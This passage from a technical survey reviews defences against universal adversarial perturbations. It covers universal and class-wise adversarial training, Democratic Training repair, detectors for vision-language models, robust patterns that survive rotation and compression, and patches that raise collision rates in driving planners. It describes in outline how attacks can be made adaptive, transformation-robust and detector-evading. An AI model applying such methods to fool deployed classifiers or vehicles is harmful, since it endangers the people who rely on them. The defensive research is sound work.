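Adversarial training avoids this problem by recomputing the perturbations as the network changes. The usual per-image form also protects against universal perturbations. An attacker who can choose a different perturbation for every image could choose the same one every time, so within a given budget the best universal attack never does more damage than the best per-image attacks. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) uses this to show that per-image training lowers an upper bound on the damage from universal perturbations. But the bound is loose, and per-image training considerably reduces the network's accuracy on clean images.

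Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, trained directly against a universal attacker:

min over w of max over ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε of (1/n) Σ J(xᵢ + v, yᵢ; w)

Here w stands for the network's weights and J for the usual loss. The attacker picks the one pattern v that raises the average loss most, and the defender picks the weights that keep this worst case as low as possible. Solving the inner problem from scratch after every change to the weights would take far too long. Shafahi and colleagues instead keep a single pattern throughout training and improve it a little with each batch of images:

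1. Add the current v to every image in the batch, and adjust the weights to lower the loss.
2. Compute the average gradient of the loss with respect to v, and take a gradient-sign step that raises the loss.
3. Clip v to the budget.

Adversarial training against a universal perturbation v takes twice as much computation as ordinary training. Per-image adversarial training with seven steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) takes about four times as much as the universal method. A more efficient version of the universal method computes the gradients for the weights and for v in the same pass through the network, which adds almost no computation to ordinary training.

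The researchers then attacked each trained network with a universal perturbation computed for that network. These are the accuracies of a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 8:

| Training | Clean images | Under a universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| Per-image, one gradient-sign step | 91.4% | 51.0% |
| Per-image, seven PGD steps | 87.3% | 86.1% |
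| Universal | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| Universal, cheaper version | 93.5% | 86.1% |

On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 10, universal training raised AlexNet's accuracy under attack from 3.9 to 42.0 percent but lowered its clean accuracy from 56.4 to 49.5 percent. The version that needs less computation reached only 28.3 percent accuracy under attack.

Universal adversarial training gives much weaker protection against an attacker who fits the perturbation to each image. Under a per-image PGD attack, the universally trained CIFAR-10 network classified 17.2 percent of images correctly, compared with 45.8 percent for the network trained on per-image PGD.

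### One training perturbation for each class

A universal pattern lowers accuracy more for some classes than for others. In *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and found that accuracy fell for every class except "bird". One likely reason is that the pattern pushed other images towards that label. Training against a single pattern therefore leaves some classes less well protected. Their method keeps a separate pattern for each class, adds it only to images of that class, and updates all the patterns together with the network's weights.

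The results below are for another wide residual network. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, followed by accuracy under a universal perturbation:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% / 20.2% | 81.9% / 5.4% |
| Per-image PGD | 86.8% / 86.1% | 60.5% / 59.8% |
| Universal | 94.4% / 89.8% | 76.0% / 71.8% |
| Class-wise universal | 94.9% / 94.8% | 77.1% / 74.0% |

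On CIFAR-10, the attack lowers the class-wise network's accuracy by only 0.1 points. It lowers the accuracy of the network trained with per-image PGD by only 0.7 points on either dataset. That network scores low mainly because it already does badly on clean images, so it is misleading for Benz and colleagues to describe per-image PGD training as the least robust of the three defences.

The largest of these tests has 100 classes. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, only about one image in a thousand would update each class pattern, so the method might work less well.

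### Repairing a finished network

*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2025) repairs a trained network using at most 5 percent of the training images, which helps someone who has downloaded the network and may not want to retrain it from scratch. The paper focuses on targeted universal perturbations.

Their method uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a layer's activity is spread over its units. They turn the activations of a layer into proportions p₁, p₂ and so on with the softmax function, and compute:

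H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

The entropy H is about 1.39 when four units are equally active, and about 0.17 when one unit has 97 percent of the total and the others have 1 percent each. Clean and perturbed pictures have similar entropy in the first layers of a network, but in the deepest layers the entropy of perturbed pictures is clearly lower and close to that of the pattern alone. This agrees with the 2020 logit correlation test, in which a targeted universal perturbation dominated the photograph.

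To repair the network, the defender changes clean images within a budget of 10/255 to lower the entropy of a deep layer, then trains the network to classify both the changed and unchanged images correctly. The defender doesn't need to compute a universal perturbation or guess the attacker's target.

The repair lowered the average targeted success rate from 79.4 to 2.8 percent across seven convolutional networks with eight target labels each. Accuracy under attack rose from 12.6 to 69.3 percent, and accuracy on clean images fell by about 2 percentage points. Success rates also fell below 3 percent on average for four other kinds of universal attack, including a patch covering 2 percent of the image and the generator of Poursaeed and colleagues.

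However, the attacker had computed all these patterns for the original networks. When Sun and colleagues computed new ones for six of the repaired networks, the average success rate was 23.6 percent, ranging from 5.8 to 40.9 percent. Accuracy under this attack was 48.6 percent, roughly 30 points below the repaired networks' clean accuracy. The repair therefore makes it much harder to force a chosen label, but an attacker who accepts any wrong label can still cause many errors.

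The comparison with other defences uses the same six networks and patterns computed before the defence:

| Defence | Targeted success | Accuracy under attack | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Training | 2.6% | 66.5% | −2.2 points |
| Added layers that rebuild vulnerable features | 1.1% | 46.8% | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on ten known patterns | 22.3% | 47.6% | 0.0 |
| TRADES, a form of per-image adversarial training | 2.2% | 81.6% | −11.0 |
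| DensePure, repeated denoising and a majority vote | 1.0% | 80.2% | −12.1 |

Fine-tuning on a fixed pool again does worst, even though the defender in this test knew the target label. The figures in the last two rows are doubtful. The six networks average about 81 percent clean accuracy, so a loss of 11 or 12 points would leave about 70 percent. Accuracy under attack is very unlikely to be ten points higher than that, and the two averages may come from a different set of networks. It is therefore unclear whether Democratic Training or per-image adversarial training protects better overall.

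### Detectors

A detector is meant to flag perturbed images without changing the classifier. Recent detectors score very high, but mostly against per-image attacks. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) reports about 99.9 percent accuracy on seven types of attack and 99.8 percent on an eighth. "Universal" in the title refers to the range of attack types. All eight compute a separate perturbation for each image, and none of these standard attacks is designed to evade a detector.

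*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes an attack detector for models that combine images and text. Its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags about 2 percent of clean images. The tests cover familiar data, a new dataset, and an attack other than the one used to choose the detector's features. The attacker does not adapt to the detector in any of these tests.

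That omission matters because, as *Learning to Verify* (2026) points out, a detector can look effective against fixed attacks and fail once the attacker includes its score in the objective. Three other detectors from 2026 faced attackers of this kind:

- *USAD* (2026) compares a set of incoming images with a set of clean ones. Its adaptive attacker has full access to the classifier and the detector, and maximises the classifier's loss minus the detector's statistic.
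- *GeoDetect* (2026) measures how an image's features lie in relation to those of a reference batch. The attacker knows the method and the score, but computes the attack with a different reference batch from the one used for detection.
- *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains its detector on PGD examples and tests it on four other per-image attacks, as well as on an attack that takes the detector into account.

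The adaptive attack on USAD gives every image its own perturbation, and the one on GeoDetect appears to do the same. A universal perturbation might be easier to detect, because it shifts every image in a batch the same way and, if targeted, produces the low entropy that Sun and colleagues measured. But an attacker could search for a universal perturbation that avoids these signs, so the detectors' high scores on per-image attacks do not show how well they would detect universal ones.

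### Rotation, scaling and compression of the pattern

Even without a defence, ordinary handling can make a perturbation less effective. If an attacker puts a transparent sticker on a camera lens, the pattern may be slightly rotated, shifted or faded before it combines with the scene. Xu and Singh (2022) modelled this in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* by transforming the pattern and then adding it to an unchanged picture.

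They define the neighbourhood of a pattern as all the versions that a given set of transformations can produce. A universal perturbation is robust if most versions in its neighbourhood still fool the network on most images. In their main tests, a version succeeds if it changes the network's labels for more than 60 percent of images. The robust success rate is the share of versions that succeed, so a rate of 90 percent does not mean that the network misclassifies 90 percent of images.

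No one can try every possible rotation, so the method, RobustUAP, estimates the rate from a random sample. To be within ψ of the true rate with a probability of at least 1 − φ, it needs this many samples:

n ≥ ln(2/φ) / (2ψ²)

With both values at 0.05, n is 738. For each batch of images, the search adjusts the pattern to raise the average loss over the sampled transformations until the estimated rate on that batch is high enough. The guarantee requires a well-defined probability distribution over the transformed patterns, and some of the transformations in the experiments do not provide one.

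These are the robust success rates on ImageNet for Inception-v3. The middle column shows a simpler method that follows the average gradient over random images and transformations:

| Change to the pattern | Standard perturbation | Simple averaging | RobustUAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by up to 20 degrees | 0.0% | 69.9% | 93.2% |
| Small shifts | 35.9% | 96.1% | 97.1% |
| Scaling, rotation by up to 5 degrees, brightness and contrast | 22.3% | 85.4% | 96.1% |
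| Rotation by up to 10 degrees, with shifts, shearing, scaling, brightness and contrast | 0.0% | 63.1% | 86.4% |

Standard universal perturbations are fragile mainly because the search for them doesn't account for transformations. Simple averaging fixes much of this problem, and RobustUAP improves on it most when the transformations are large.

An attacker may not know how the pattern will be altered, so Xu and Singh trained another pattern on random combinations of basic changes in space, colour and frequency. It had robust success rates of 73.3 percent under JPEG compression and 78.8 percent under simulated fog, although it was trained on neither. A pattern trained only on fog reached 95.2 percent in fog but 3.9 percent under JPEG compression.

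Xu and Singh also adapted adversarial training to these attacks. On CIFAR-10, only 0.4 percent of transformed patterns then passed the 60 percent test, compared with 0.2 percent after standard adversarial training. Their method had a higher clean accuracy, 90.1 percent compared with 83.5 percent, and training took 12 minutes instead of 48. The test favours the defence, since a pattern that fools the network on 55 percent of images would count as a failed attack.

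They had no printer suitable for high-resolution transparent stickers, so they did not test the patterns on a real camera.

### Pictures that pass through an online platform

An online platform processes the whole picture after the attacker has added the perturbation. Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, studied attacks under this condition on classifiers that distinguish AI-made pictures from photographs. The attack aims to make an AI-made picture pass as real after simulated resizing, JPEG-style compression and screenshot distortion. The perturbation can change only a band at the top or bottom of the picture, like a meme caption. The band covers 22 percent of the height, and the L-infinity budget is 16/255. The search averages over random versions of the processing, much as Xu and Singh's does over transformations.

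With the band at the bottom, a single universal pattern made a CLIP-based detector classify 34.5 percent of AI-made pictures as real, compared with 5.5 percent when the pictures were unperturbed and 78.0 percent when each had its own perturbation. The detector's score for ranking AI-made pictures above real ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.996 to 0.923 under the universal attack and to 0.705 under the per-image attack.

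The exact gap is uncertain because the figures for the per-image attack are inconsistent. If half of the test pictures are AI-made and 78 percent of those pass as real, overall accuracy can be at most 61 percent, but the paper lists 88.5 percent. The universal attack's listed accuracy, 82.5 percent, is consistent with its error rate.

The choice of pictures may also have made the detector unusually easy to fool. The photographs come from STL-10, whose images are only 96 pixels wide, and Budhkar and colleagues resized everything to 224 pixels, so the detector could have learned partly to recognise blurred enlargements. Budhkar and colleagues also give no success rates for the same attacks without platform processing. The experiment therefore shows that a universal pattern can survive the processing, but not how much the processing weakens it.

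### Driving tests

Driving adds changes in distance and viewing angle. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) tested universal patches on four planners, networks that choose a car's path from a fixed list of candidates. They digitally pasted a patch onto vehicles in scenes from the NAVSIM driving benchmark, resizing it to cover half of the box around each vehicle. The attacker had full access to the planner, and during the search for a patch, they randomly rotated, shifted, rescaled and sheared it.

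These are the shares of scenarios with a collision for which the planner was at fault, in percent:

| Planner | No patch | Random patch | Universal patch | Separate perturbation for each frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3 | 2.2 | 13.6 | 38.4 |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3 | 9.2 | 10.7 | 50.7 |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6 | 2.6 | 9.1 | 45.0 |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 25.8 |

The last column shows results for a faint digital perturbation of the whole front camera image, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. That attack requires access to the camera feed, while a patch only has to be visible on a nearby vehicle. The universal patch clearly affects DiffusionDrive and GTRS-Aug but has little effect on GTRS-DP. Bouzidi and colleagues optimised the patch across all the scenes, apparently including those in the test, so the collision rates could be lower in new places. They used no printed patch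 or real car, although they call the attack physical.

A second driving study, *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026; manuscript dated 2023), is even narrower. It added one faint pattern to every frame of a short driving video to change both steering and speed. It used 14 videos of 15 to 66 frames, computed a separate pattern for each video, and tested it on the frames used to compute it. The L-infinity budget was 2 for simulated videos and 5 for real ones.

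The patterns changed the steering angle by an average of 29.2 and 25.6 degrees on two driving models tested with simulated videos, and by 3.5 degrees on a third model tested with real videos. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from the videos, because the third model also receives information about motion between frames, which the attacker left unchanged. The videos were recorded in advance, so a wrong steering command never affected the next frame. In a moving car, the error could grow as the car left its lane, or the pattern could stop working once the view no longer resembled the video.

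### Attacks that these defences leave untested

None of these studies tests a defence against semantic-aware universal perturbations or class-selective patterns, although the KAIST group developed both the class-selective attacks and the class-wise training method. The closest thing to a defence test for multi-attacks is Fort's finding that averaging several networks reduces the number of images one pattern can control. Adversarial training left Inception-v3 as easy to reprogram as before.

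Per-image adversarial training offers some protection in principle, because a network that resists every per-image perturbation within a budget also resists every fixed pattern within it, including a class-selective one. However, the class-selective attacks on ImageNet used an L-infinity budget of 15, and in 2018 Shafahi and colleagues knew of no ImageNet network that could resist untargeted per-image attacks even at 10.

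Semantic-aware frames fall outside such a budget because their pixels can take any value. Cropping a few pixels from each edge would presumably remove the 6-pixel frame that Li and colleagues used, but an attacker who knew about the cropping could place the frame further in. A detector might also work, since the perturbed images formed a compact group far from the clean images in the model's feature space. But the attacker has full access to the model and could try to find a pattern that keeps the two groups closer together.
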